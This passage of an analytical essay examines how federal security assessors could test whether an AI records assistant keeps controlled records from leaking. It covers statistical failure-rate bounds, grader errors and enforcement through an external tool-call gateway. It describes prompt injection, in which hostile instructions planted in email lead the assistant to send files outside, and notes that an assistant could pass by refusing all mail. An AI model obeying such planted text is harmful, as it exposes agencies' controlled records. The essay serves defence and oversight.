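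Assessors' tests are correspondingly modest. Utah State University has a guide to a malware requirement in the Defense Department's contractor certification program, which is separate from SP 800-53A but requires much the same evidence. In the guide, the assessor reviews the scanner's configuration, update schedule and incident logs, and asks staff how they detect and block malware. The assessor then checks that protection is running, alerts work, and the scanner detects a harmless test file.

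The catalog has a similar test in enhancement SI-3(6), under which the agency introduces known benign code and verifies that the scanner detects and reports it. Testers often use the EICAR file, a short, harmless text string that antivirus makers have agreed to flag. A scanner that flags it is evidently switched on and connected to the alert system, but the result doesn't show how many real threats it would catch. CSF Tools doesn't list SI-3(6) in any of the baselines, so an agency doesn't have to run even this test unless it adds the enhancement itself.

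NIST relies on other controls to handle the threats that scanners miss. Its discussion of SI-3 mentions secure coding, configuration management, trusted procurement and monitoring for cases where detection fails. It also lists "artificial intelligence techniques" among the ways to detect malicious code that has no known signature. The catalog therefore already allows an agency to use fallible AI as a security mechanism.

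An agency can also group related controls into what NIST calls a capability. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* explains that the failure of one control, or even several, may not affect the overall capability. For the records assistant, the capability might be keeping controlled records inside the agency through the model's refusals, a mail filter and staff who review the logs. The assessor would still record a finding on each determination statement, but the official could see that when the model fails, the other safeguards usually prevent a leak.

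The precedent is most useful to an agency that presents its model this way, as one layer among several. The assessor could confirm that the agency runs the approved version of the model, that the instructions contain the rule, that the model refuses a plainly forbidden request, and that an alert reaches the security staff. If the agency had worded its assistant's control like SI-3, the assessor could honestly record a finding of "satisfied."

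### Whether the mechanism works

One reply is that such a finding shows only that the agency has installed the mechanism and connected it properly. NIST expects more from an assessment, which according to the executive summary should give officials evidence of the controls' effectiveness. SI-3 is meant to detect and eradicate malicious code, and an assessor who watches a scanner flag a harmless file learns little about how well the scanner does either. On this argument, the precedent shows only that assessors have tolerated a gap in their evidence, which is a poor reason to accept the same gap for language models.

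For malware scanners, other evidence partly fills the gap. Independent laboratories test scanners against large collections of real malware and publish the detection rates, which an agency can consult before buying one. A scanner with the same settings and updates should perform about as well on the agency's laptops as in the laboratory. The records assistant has no comparable figure because no laboratory has tested the model in the agency's own setup.

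The precedent also fits AC-4 poorly. A scanner that stops 95 percent of malware can satisfy SI-3, which requires the agency to run and maintain a scanner, but a mail gateway that let through one forbidden message in 20 would fail AC-4, because the assessor has to determine that the agency's authorizations are enforced.

NIST could have included a level of performance in SI-3, since it did so elsewhere. In the 2014 edition's procedure for SC-40(1), which concerns deliberate interference with wireless links, the assessor determines whether cryptographic mechanisms "achieve organization-defined level of protection" against that interference. The agency chooses the level. The procedure for SC-40(2), on making wireless signals harder to detect, works the same way.

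These two controls support the view that the existing procedures can handle a measured result, because the agency can put the number in a blank and the assessor can still record one of the two usual findings. But they also weaken the precedent of SI-3, SI-8 and SI-4, where NIST left no such blank. Assessors could find those controls satisfied without saying how often the mechanism failed, which is what an official most needs to know about the records assistant.

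### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST has been developing its own guidance since 2025, a set of overlays called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It published a concept paper in August that year. An overlay is a ready-made set of adjustments to the catalog for one kind of system. It can select controls, suggest values for their blanks, change their wording, and explain how they apply.

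An executive order of September 29, 2026, on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On October 20, NIST renamed the COSAiS project COSIS, and the project page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST did not change its earlier documents, which still refer to AI. The new term applies to everything the project already covered, including fairly simple predictive models. It also clashes with the control catalog, where the "SI" in control numbers such as SI-3 still stands for System and Information Integrity.

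The project covers five cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The records assistant is partly a generative assistant and partly a single agent, because it answers questions in text and also sends mail.

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, for discussion at a workshop. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned an overview and four volumes of overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and agents. It intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027. On December 2, 2026, the project page listed the concept paper and the outline but no public draft. Agencies will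 not be required to use the finished overlays.

The outline contains no assessment procedures. Its template for each control has places for the stage of the AI life cycle, assumptions, parameter values, changes to the control's wording, extra discussion and related attacks, but none for determination statements, assessment methods or objects. NIST assumes that the agency already has a process for assessing controls.

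The outline covers eleven example controls. NIST adds discussion to all of them and suggests parameter values for one, RA-5, under which an agency would scan for vulnerabilities after significant changes to a model. NIST doesn't change the wording of any of the eleven controls. Since the determination statements follow that wording, an assessor who used these examples would decide the same points as before.

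Some of the new discussion would still be useful to an assessor. SA-15(1) has developers define quality metrics, and NIST suggests that these include "acceptable levels of trust and reliability" as benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. It adds that an agency is not expected to deploy a model that misses its own metrics. This comes close to requiring a success rate, although the agency chooses the metric, the attacks and the passing level. For SC-7(10), on preventing data from leaking out, NIST suggests testing for places where an attacker could enter data that helps extract the model's training data.

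Other advice would not transfer well to the records assistant. For SI-3(8), on unauthorized commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This could work for one of the outline's two use cases, a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor data, but it would not catch an ordinary English sentence asking the assistant to forward a file. NIST's eleven examples and its longer list of candidates both omit AC-4, though the longer list includes SI-10(3), on predictable behavior. NIST describes the selection as incomplete, and the volumes on generative AI and agents may well include AC-4.

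### MITRE's questions for assessors

MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that runs research centers for the federal government, published *SAFE-AI*, a framework for assessors, a few months before NIST's concept paper. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that AI systems have "unique and often non-deterministic behaviors" and warn that assessors who use criteria from traditional systems may fail to address important threats. Even so, they conclude that "the assessment process can remain largely the same", and they leave the reporting requirements unchanged. In their view, assessors mainly need to learn about the new threats and the controls that address them.

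Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect. They divide an AI system into its operating environment, software platform, models and data, and match each threat with controls for the relevant parts. For the threat of disclosing sensitive information, which includes prompts that induce a model to leak data, they assign AC-4 to all four parts. An assessor who followed this would have to ask about information flow at the model as well as at the network boundary. They add that every route by which information might leak can be hard to find, so some monitoring will have to continue after the controls are in place.

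Proponents of this view also address agencies that rent a model. Most controls on a rented AI service are what NIST calls hybrid, meaning that the provider carries out part of the control and the agency the rest. The agency has to establish and document who does what. For AC-4, the provider might be responsible for keeping customers' data separate, while the agency remains responsible for where its assistant sends mail.

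The main aid for assessors in *SAFE-AI* is an appendix of more than 30 pages of interview questions and answers. Assessors add these to their assessment plan and put the questions to system owners and other staff. *SAFE-AI* has no corresponding appendix of test cases. With the right questions, assessors can discover that an agency has never considered prompt injection or doesn't know which version of a model it is running, but they can't establish how often the records assistant breaks its rule.

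Kressel and colleagues exclude reliability, fairness and explainability from their scope because they consider these topics not directly related to security. This is reasonable for a system whose unreliable answers only waste an employee's time. But if an agency depends on a model's refusals to keep controlled records from leaving, the reliability of those refusals is a security matter.

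## The view that a control test should become a statistical estimate

NIST already lets agencies write a level of performance into a few controls, such as SC-40(1) on wireless interference. A third view is that agencies should do the same wherever a language model enforces a rule. The assessor would estimate how often the records assistant breaks the rule, instead of reporting whether it obeyed when tested. The finding would depend on three numbers: the failure rate in the test, a confidence bound showing how much higher the true rate could plausibly be, and a threshold, which is the highest rate the agency will accept.

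*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws a similar idea from aviation. Aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. The researchers suggest that reliability thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI in the same way.

### A determination statement with a number in it

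An agency that followed this view could replace AC-4's determination statement, for the records assistant, with something like this:

> The records assistant, in the configuration named in the assessment plan, attempts to send a controlled record outside the agency in less than [organization-defined maximum failure rate] of runs on requests drawn from [organization-defined request population], at a confidence level of [organization-defined percentage].

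The maximum failure rate might be 1 percent and the confidence level 95 percent. The request population takes more work to define. It might consist of employees' requests to send, forward or share a controlled record when the recipient has no agency account, along with the mail and files the assistant would normally fetch. The agency could collect such requests during a pilot, change the names and replace the real records with dummy ones.

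A test result applies only to the population of requests that was sampled. Suppose half the requests come with hostile instructions planted in the mail, and the assistant fails on 2 percent of those and on none of the others. The overall failure rate of 1 percent describes neither half, so the agency should test each as a separate population with its own threshold. Even then, the rate for hostile requests may not hold under real attack, because attackers do not choose their messages at random.

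"Attempts" includes every command to send a controlled record outside, even one that a mail filter later blocks, so the result measures only the model's behavior.

The statement is satisfied if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold. If the assessor has made too few runs to bring the bound that low, the finding is other than satisfied.

The obvious objection is that the new statement weakens the control, because it allows up to one exception in a hundred and the agency's policy on controlled records allows none. An assessor could not make that change alone. The agency would have to adopt the new wording, and the authorizing official would have to accept in writing that the assistant may sometimes try to send a controlled record outside. Defenders can answer that an official who relies on a model's refusals already accepts some failure rate without knowing what it is. That answer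 is persuasive where only a model can do the job, but less so where ordinary code could block the message.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is *p* and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long clean series is unlikely if *p* is high. The assessor can therefore look for the value of *p* at which such a series would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

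(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives the upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, the fifth root of 0.05 is about 0.55, so the bound is about 45 percent. Five clean runs are therefore weak evidence, because an assistant that broke the rule 45 percent of the time would still produce them in about one test in 20. To find the number of runs needed for a chosen bound *p*, the assessor solves the same equation for *n*, which gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), and rounds up.

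| Highest failure rate still plausible after a clean test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| About 45% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of clean runs. It works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the tolerance is one forbidden email in 10,000 attempts, for example, the assessor needs about 30,000 clean runs.

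The 95 percent confidence level means that an assistant with a true failure rate of 1 percent or more has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-run test. It does not mean that an assistant that passed has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below 1 percent, since that also depends on how good such assistants usually are.

The guarantee also fails if the agency can repeat the test until it passes. Suppose an assistant has a true rate of 1 percent, and the agency runs the whole test up to three times and submits a pass if it gets one. The chance of a pass rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. The assessment plan should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, and the report should include every test the agency ran.

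### Acceptable systems that fail

The 299-run test also rejects many assistants that meet the requirement. If an assistant's true rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted maximum, its chance of 299 clean runs is 0.995^299, or about 22 percent, so it would fail nearly four times out of five. Even an assistant with a rate of 0.1 percent would fail about one time in four.

More runs reduce this error, as long as the assessor allows a few failures. Under every plan in the table, an assistant with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but a better assistant's chance varies widely from plan to plan.

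| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | Over 99% |
| About 2,900 | 20 | 94% | Over 99% |

Manufacturers make the same trade-off when they inspect a sample from a batch of parts. It is awkward for a federal agency because, under the largest plan, an assessor could record AC-4 as satisfied and attach transcripts of 20 attempts to send controlled records outside. That finding would rest on sounder evidence about a 1 percent threshold than one based on five clean runs, but many officials would be more reluctant to sign it.

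### Repeated runs of one prompt

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt generally are not. Consider two assistants that each have a failure rate of 1 percent. One fails in 1 percent of runs whatever the request. The other always fails on 1 request in 100 and never on the rest. An assessor who picks one request at random and runs it 299 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing the first assistant fail, but only a 1 percent chance of seeing the second fail.

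Most models probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with a within-prompt correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of two different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt has the same outcome. When the assessor runs each prompt *m* times, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

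With 100 prompts, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound is about 1.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 independent runs. At the same correlation, the 4,000 runs in the plan described earlier, 20 for each of 200 requests, would be equivalent to about 381 independent runs. An assessor limited to 1,000 runs learns the most about the overall failure rate by running 1,000 different prompts once each.

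An assessor can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. The assessor has to use a value from a similar system that sometimes failed, or assume one. The most cautious assumption is a correlation of 1. The 100 prompts then count as only 100 runs, however often the assessor repeats them, and the bound is about 3 percent.

Different prompts can also resemble one another. If the assessor produces 1,000 requests by putting new names into 20 templates, the effective sample size may be closer to 20 than to 1,000.

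Repeating a test still helps the agency find out what kind of failure it has. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs in all. They report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They add that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developer can work on those tasks or keep the agent away from them, but can do neither if it fails on different tasks each time.

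In the same study, accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. Agencies therefore have a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is more reliable. Newer models may differ, but an agency would have to measure its own assistant's reliability to find out.

### Errors made by an automated grader

Few assessors have time to read 3,000 transcripts and decide whether each run broke the rule. Code can grade the clearest cases by checking the log for a command to send mail, comparing the recipient's address with the agency's list and searching the message for a unique string planted in each dummy record. But that search would miss a summary of the record in the assistant's own words. Assessors can have a second language model read the transcripts, though it will also make mistakes.

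Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 10 of 1,000 runs. The grader catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs. It will flag about eight real violations and about ten clean runs, so the measured rate is 1.8 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and most of the flags are false. In general, if the grader catches a share *s* of violations and flags a share *f* of clean runs, the measured rate *q* and the true rate *p* are related by

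q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The assessor can use the second equation to correct the result, but when violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the measured rate is 1.79 percent, the true rate is 1 percent when *f* is 1 percent, but 1.6 percent when *f* is 0.5 percent, which is above the agency's threshold.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a test that allows no failures. With this grader, an assistant that never broke the rule would get through 299 runs without a flag only about 5 percent of the time. Having a person check every flag solves this, and takes little work when there are few flags.

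Missed violations are harder to deal with because nothing draws attention to them. If the grader catches only 80 percent of violations, 299 runs without a detected violation exclude failure rates above about 1.25 percent, not 1 percent, and the assessor needs 373 runs to exclude rates above 1 percent. The assessor can estimate the share that the grader misses by giving it transcripts of known violations. By the same zero-failure formula, a grader that catches 59 out of 59 lets the assessor exclude a miss rate above 5 percent. But those 59 should resemble the violations that the assistant would produce, and an assistant that rarely breaks the rule supplies few examples.

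The Princeton researchers found a related problem in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer service requests. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so an agent could confidently solve a task and still lose credit. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* also describes how the researchers used a language model to check transcripts against fixed constraints. The model quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. The quotes make false alarms quick to dismiss, but they cannot reveal violations the model missed. The severity ratings distinguish between failures that the failure rate counts equally, such as one outdated contract and a folder of personnel files.

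### NIST's guidance on evaluating models

NIST has started to publish statistical guidance on evaluating AI, separately from SP 800-53A. Its AI center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that a program scores. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

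The draft describes two sources of variation: the random sampling of the model's output and the choice of test items. An assessor encounters the first when repeating a prompt and the second when choosing prompts. The draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement.

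On February 19, NIST followed the draft with a statistical publication, AI 800-3. According to NIST's *New Report*, AI 800-3 separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the items in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider universe of similar items. For the records assistant, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the failure rate on the assessor's own 300 requests, and generalized accuracy corresponds to the failure rate over the whole request population, which is the population the rewritten determination statement concerns.

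Estimates of a model's generalized accuracy, its accuracy on the wider set of questions a benchmark represents, are more uncertain than estimates of its accuracy on the benchmark itself, because the evaluator could have drawn other questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

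NIST also demonstrated a generalized linear mixed model, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model, and separates variation between questions from variation among repeated answers to the same question. In one comparison, a set of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, their answers to each table question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between table questions. The average alone would have hidden this difference, which determines how much an assessor gains from repeating prompts.

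The method often gives narrower confidence intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. It is probably less useful for a rule that the assistant rarely breaks. Models that score 83 percent produce many wrong answers to analyze, whereas an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce about one in 1,000 runs.

Neither of NIST's announcements mentions control assessments, and other recent guidance only partly fills the gap. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced in August, presents a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published evaluation practices in July but left out refusal testing and evaluations of agents, both of which an assessor of the records assistant would need.

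NIST's numbering has changed along with its terminology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a November 9 draft classification of attacks, is numbered SP 2400-102 and describes the earlier AI 100-2 series as "historical". On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened SP 2400-801, which is about measuring how much AI improves what people can do, for comment. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31, but the news list for NIST's AI center, which runs to late November, shows no final version. The final version may well have a 2400 number.

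### Error rates for biometric login

Federal rules already set a numerical limit on errors for systems that recognize fingerprints or faces. SP 800-63B is NIST's guidance on how people log in to government services online. It limits the false match rate, the share of comparisons in which the system accepts one person's biometric as another's. The limit used to be 1 in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported in 2023 that a draft revision tightened it to 1 in 10,000, and the final version (Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2025) kept that limit.

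SP 800-53 allows for such a number in enhancement IA-5(12), which requires biometric mechanisms to meet quality requirements that the agency defines. The agency can specify a false match rate as one of those requirements, and an assessor can compare a laboratory's result with it.

Showing a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match, by the rule of three. A laboratory can get close with 245 people, because comparing each person with every other gives 29,890 pairs. But the pairs aren't fully independent, because a person whose fingerprint resembles many others appears in 244 of them, much as one badly handled prompt appears in every repeated run.

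FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login products, sets out its test rules in *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The document's revision history lists separate sections on the rule of three and on bootstrapping, for both false accepts and false rejects. In bootstrapping, the tester repeatedly draws a new group at random from the people tested, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the error rate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who took part. Assessors could resample prompts in the same way, although after a test with no failures, every new group would also show zero failures. FIDO needs limits on both kinds of error because a device that rejected everyone would never make a false match. Similarly, the records assistant could pass its AC-4 test by refusing to send any mail.

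Biometric matching is easier to test than the records assistant. The tester knows whose finger is on the sensor, so grading a comparison takes no judgment. The relevant population is people, and a laboratory can recruit them by age, sex and other characteristics. Every trial is the same kind of event, and every agency that buys the product can use one laboratory's result. The false match rate also covers only people who are not trying to imitate someone else, and testers measure resistance to fake fingerprints and photographs separately.

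### Entropy sources

The other precedent concerns entropy sources, which are components that produce unpredictable bits, often from electrical noise, so that software can make encryption keys nobody can guess. NIST specifies their design requirements and validation tests in SP 800-90B, published in January 2018.

The test estimates min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy per toss, while a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has 0.74. The manufacturer claims a value, and a laboratory collects data to check it. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a laboratory's description of the service, lists one million samples from a continuous run and another million from 1,000 restarts, with 1,000 samples taken after each. Kelsey, presenting the second draft of SP 800-90B in 2016, defined a restart as a power cycle, hard reset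 or reboot.

The restarts guard against a device that produces varied bits for hours but begins with nearly the same ones each time someone switches it on, a failure that a single long run could not reveal. In the check that *Care and Feeding of SP800-90B* describes, the laboratory puts the restart samples into a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, counts the most common symbol in each row and column, and takes the highest count. It then calculates how likely so high a count would be by chance. A device that fails receives no entropy credit. The designers meant the test to reject a sound device only 1 percent of the time, whereas the 299-run test does not set this error rate in advance.

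Hall (2021), in *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop*, describes the entropy estimate as support for the manufacturer's claim and notes that the methods rely on statistical assumptions. The laboratory also reviews the noise source's design and operation. Engineers can often explain from physics why a circuit should be noisy and how noisy it should be, but nobody can give a comparable account of why a language model refuses a request.

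Laboratories have also doubted whether the required data are enough. UL (2019), a testing company, told NIST that a single estimate is not very informative because repeated estimates from an unchanging source vary. It routinely requested at least 100 million samples and divided them into smaller sets for repeated assessment. A noise source can easily produce that many samples, and the samples don't need grading.

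An entropy source in use continually runs health tests on its output. As Kelsey explained in 2023, designers of these tests have to balance false alarms from a working source against undetected failures of a weak one. An agency that set a threshold for its records assistant would have to balance the same two errors with far less data.

### Failure rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 describe limits on what testing can show about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Both papers concern systems such as flight controls, for which a common target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

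Under the zero-failure formula, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one per billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli considered ways around this. One was to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but they found that this also takes an impractical amount of testing when the target failure rate is so low. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 1,000 cases, both will fail on the same case only once in a million, provided their failures are independent. Experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they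 do so at such low rates would take as much testing as before. An agency that has a second language model check the first faces the same problem. If each misses 1 percent of forbidden emails, the pair misses 0.01 percent only if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for a certain time without failure should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that *n* clean runs will be followed by *n* more is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1). After 299 clean runs, that is 300/599, or almost exactly one half. An official with no other evidence should therefore expect about an even chance of at least one attempted leak in the next 299 requests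 of the same kind. Other evidence, such as a good design process or experience with similar systems, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it could not support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

An agency's requirement might be much less strict. Suppose employees make 100 requests a day that belong to the stated population. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the assistant would attempt an average of one leak a day. To hold the average to one a year, the agency needs a rate of 1 in 36,500, and the assessor needs about 109,000 independent clean runs. Computers could complete these in days or weeks, far less time than the flight control tests would need, but it would be difficult to find 109,000 distinct requests that represent what employees will ask. If the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of clean runs, a person would also have to review more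 than 1,000 false alarms. If the agency changes the model or its instructions afterward, the result describes a system that the agency no longer runs.

If a policy allows no leaks, no number of runs would be enough, because each clean run lowers the bound on the leak rate but never brings it to zero.

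## The view that controls should be enforced and tested outside the model

If a policy allows no leaks, an agency can enforce it in the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands instead of relying on the model to comply. On this view, the model is an untrusted component that might issue any command. A separate program, the enforcement point, allows or blocks each action by fixed rules, and the assessor tests that program instead of estimating how often the model misbehaves.

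### The reference monitor

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported how a panel of experts thought this could be done safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The panel did not try to predict what a malicious user's programs would do.

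Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

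GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely and testers had broken into it several times.

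Anderson thought such break-in tests were poor evidence of security. If a team of hired attackers fails, the system's security is still unknown. Similarly, an assessor who has seen a language model refuse every request still doesn't know how secure it is. Clark Weissman, a member of the panel, had already designed a system using a different approach. His *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* describes isolating the security mechanism from the rest of the system so that people could check whether it was correct and complete.

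NIST has made the idea a control, AC-25. It requires a reference monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing", for whichever access control policies the agency names. AC-25 isn't in the low, moderate or high baseline, so an agency has to add it. NIST discusses the monitor as a component of an operating system, but an agency could select AC-25 for the records assistant's one firm rule.

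*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with operating systems and argues that a rule in a model's instructions meets none of the three requirements. Text in a hostile email can override the rule, the model may not apply it in every run, and nobody can fully analyze the weights.

### Three controls on a tool call

The records assistant acts only through its commands to tools, known as tool calls. An enforcement point can apply three access controls to them.

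NIST applies AC-3, access enforcement, to "users or processes acting on behalf of users", which includes the assistant. When the assistant requests a file, the enforcement point checks whether the employee using the assistant may open that file.

Under enhancement AC-4(1), the enforcement point can compare the destination with a label that records how sensitive the information is or where it came from. In NIST's example, an object labeled Secret may flow to a destination labeled Secret, but an object labeled Top Secret may not.

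AC-6, least privilege, limits which tools the assistant has. If no employee needs it to delete mail, the agency shouldn't give it a delete command. Enhancement AC-6(8) prevents software the agency selects from running with higher privileges than the person using it. Without that limit, an employee could get a file they aren't allowed to open by asking an assistant whose account can open every file in the agency.

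*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, recommends a stricter version of least privilege, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. Its author, David C, takes the idea from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading an outsider's email, the records assistant would have only the access that the agency would give that outsider, which presumably excludes contract files.

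### A gateway with 24 cases

Suppose the agency routes every tool call through a gateway. When the assistant tries to send an email, the gateway uses three facts:

- the employee's role, which is either staff member or records officer
- the label on the information, which is public, internal, controlled or restricted (a controlled record that only some offices may see)
- the destination, which is the employee's own office, another part of the agency or an outside address

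Two roles, four labels and three destinations make 24 cases. The agency decides each one in advance. The table shows one possible set of rules, listing which roles may send for each label and destination.

| Label | Employee's own office | Elsewhere in the agency | Outside the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Both roles | Both roles | Both roles |
| Internal | Both roles | Both roles | Records officers only |
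| Controlled | Both roles | Both roles | Neither role |
| Restricted | Both roles | Records officers only | Neither role |

These rules allow 18 cases and block six. Blocking the four in the "Neither role" cells enforces the agency's policy that controlled records must not leave.

The gateway takes the role from the employee's login, the label from its own records and the destination from the address in the command. It then looks up the case, sends or blocks the email, and logs the result. If a message has several recipients, it checks each one and blocks the whole message if any check fails. It also blocks the message if it cannot determine one of the three facts. Adding "unknown" as a possible value for each fact gives 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 cases, and the gateway blocks the message in all 36 new ones.

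The wording of a request does not affect the gateway's decision. However an employee phrases a request, and whatever a hostile email argues, every resulting attempt to send mail falls into one of the 60 cases. These are true equivalence classes because the gateway's code uses nothing about an attempt except which case it falls into.

### How the assessor's methods apply

An assessor can examine the gateway as they would a conventional mail filter, by tracing the agency's policy to the table of rules and then to the code, which may be a few hundred lines long. In interviews, the developers can again give definite answers that the assessor can confirm by testing.

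The assessor can test the gateway without running the model. A short program can submit a command for each of the 60 cases directly to the gateway and compare the results with the table. One run of each case is enough if the gateway's code uses no randomness and keeps no memory of earlier commands.

The assessor should then test the gateway in place, since a correct gateway is useless if the mail tool isn't connected to it. One way is to replace the model with a script that tries to send every kind of record to every kind of address. If the gateway stops all the script's forbidden attempts, it will also stop the same attempts by a model that an attacker has misled.

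*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proves a general form of this claim. The paper defines a small mathematical model of a program that checks each tool call before it runs, and shows that no forbidden call gets through, no matter what text the language model produces. The proof assumes that the checks are correct and that every action passes through them. It doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the computer running the checks, or a policy that changes between a check and the action.

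Lo and colleagues also show in their experiments that keeping an agent within its authority is separate from getting work done. They ran seven business tasks five times each on seven language models, keeping the limits on the models' authority the same but presenting choices to the models in two different ways. With the first, six models completed all 35 runs and the seventh completed 30. With the second, each model completed between 21 and 35.

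The 60 cases cover only the gateway's final decision, so the assessor also has to test how the gateway obtains each fact. An email address can have almost any form, but the code that classifies it follows only a few paths, so the assessor can choose examples for each path. Useful examples include an outside address that imitates the agency's, a mailing list with outside members and an agency account that forwards its mail elsewhere. This is ordinary software testing, and assessors can make the usual mistakes in it.

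### How labels follow information

The assistant rarely sends a file exactly as it found it. It might write a summary or quote a paragraph, and the new text has no label of its own. The gateway therefore keeps a label for the whole session, which is always the strictest label of anything the assistant has read so far. One session might go as follows:

1. The employee opens a session, and the gateway labels it public.
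2. The assistant reads an internal memo. The session becomes internal.
3. The assistant reads a controlled contract file. The session becomes controlled.
4. The assistant reads a public web page. The session stays controlled, because reading less sensitive material never lowers the label.
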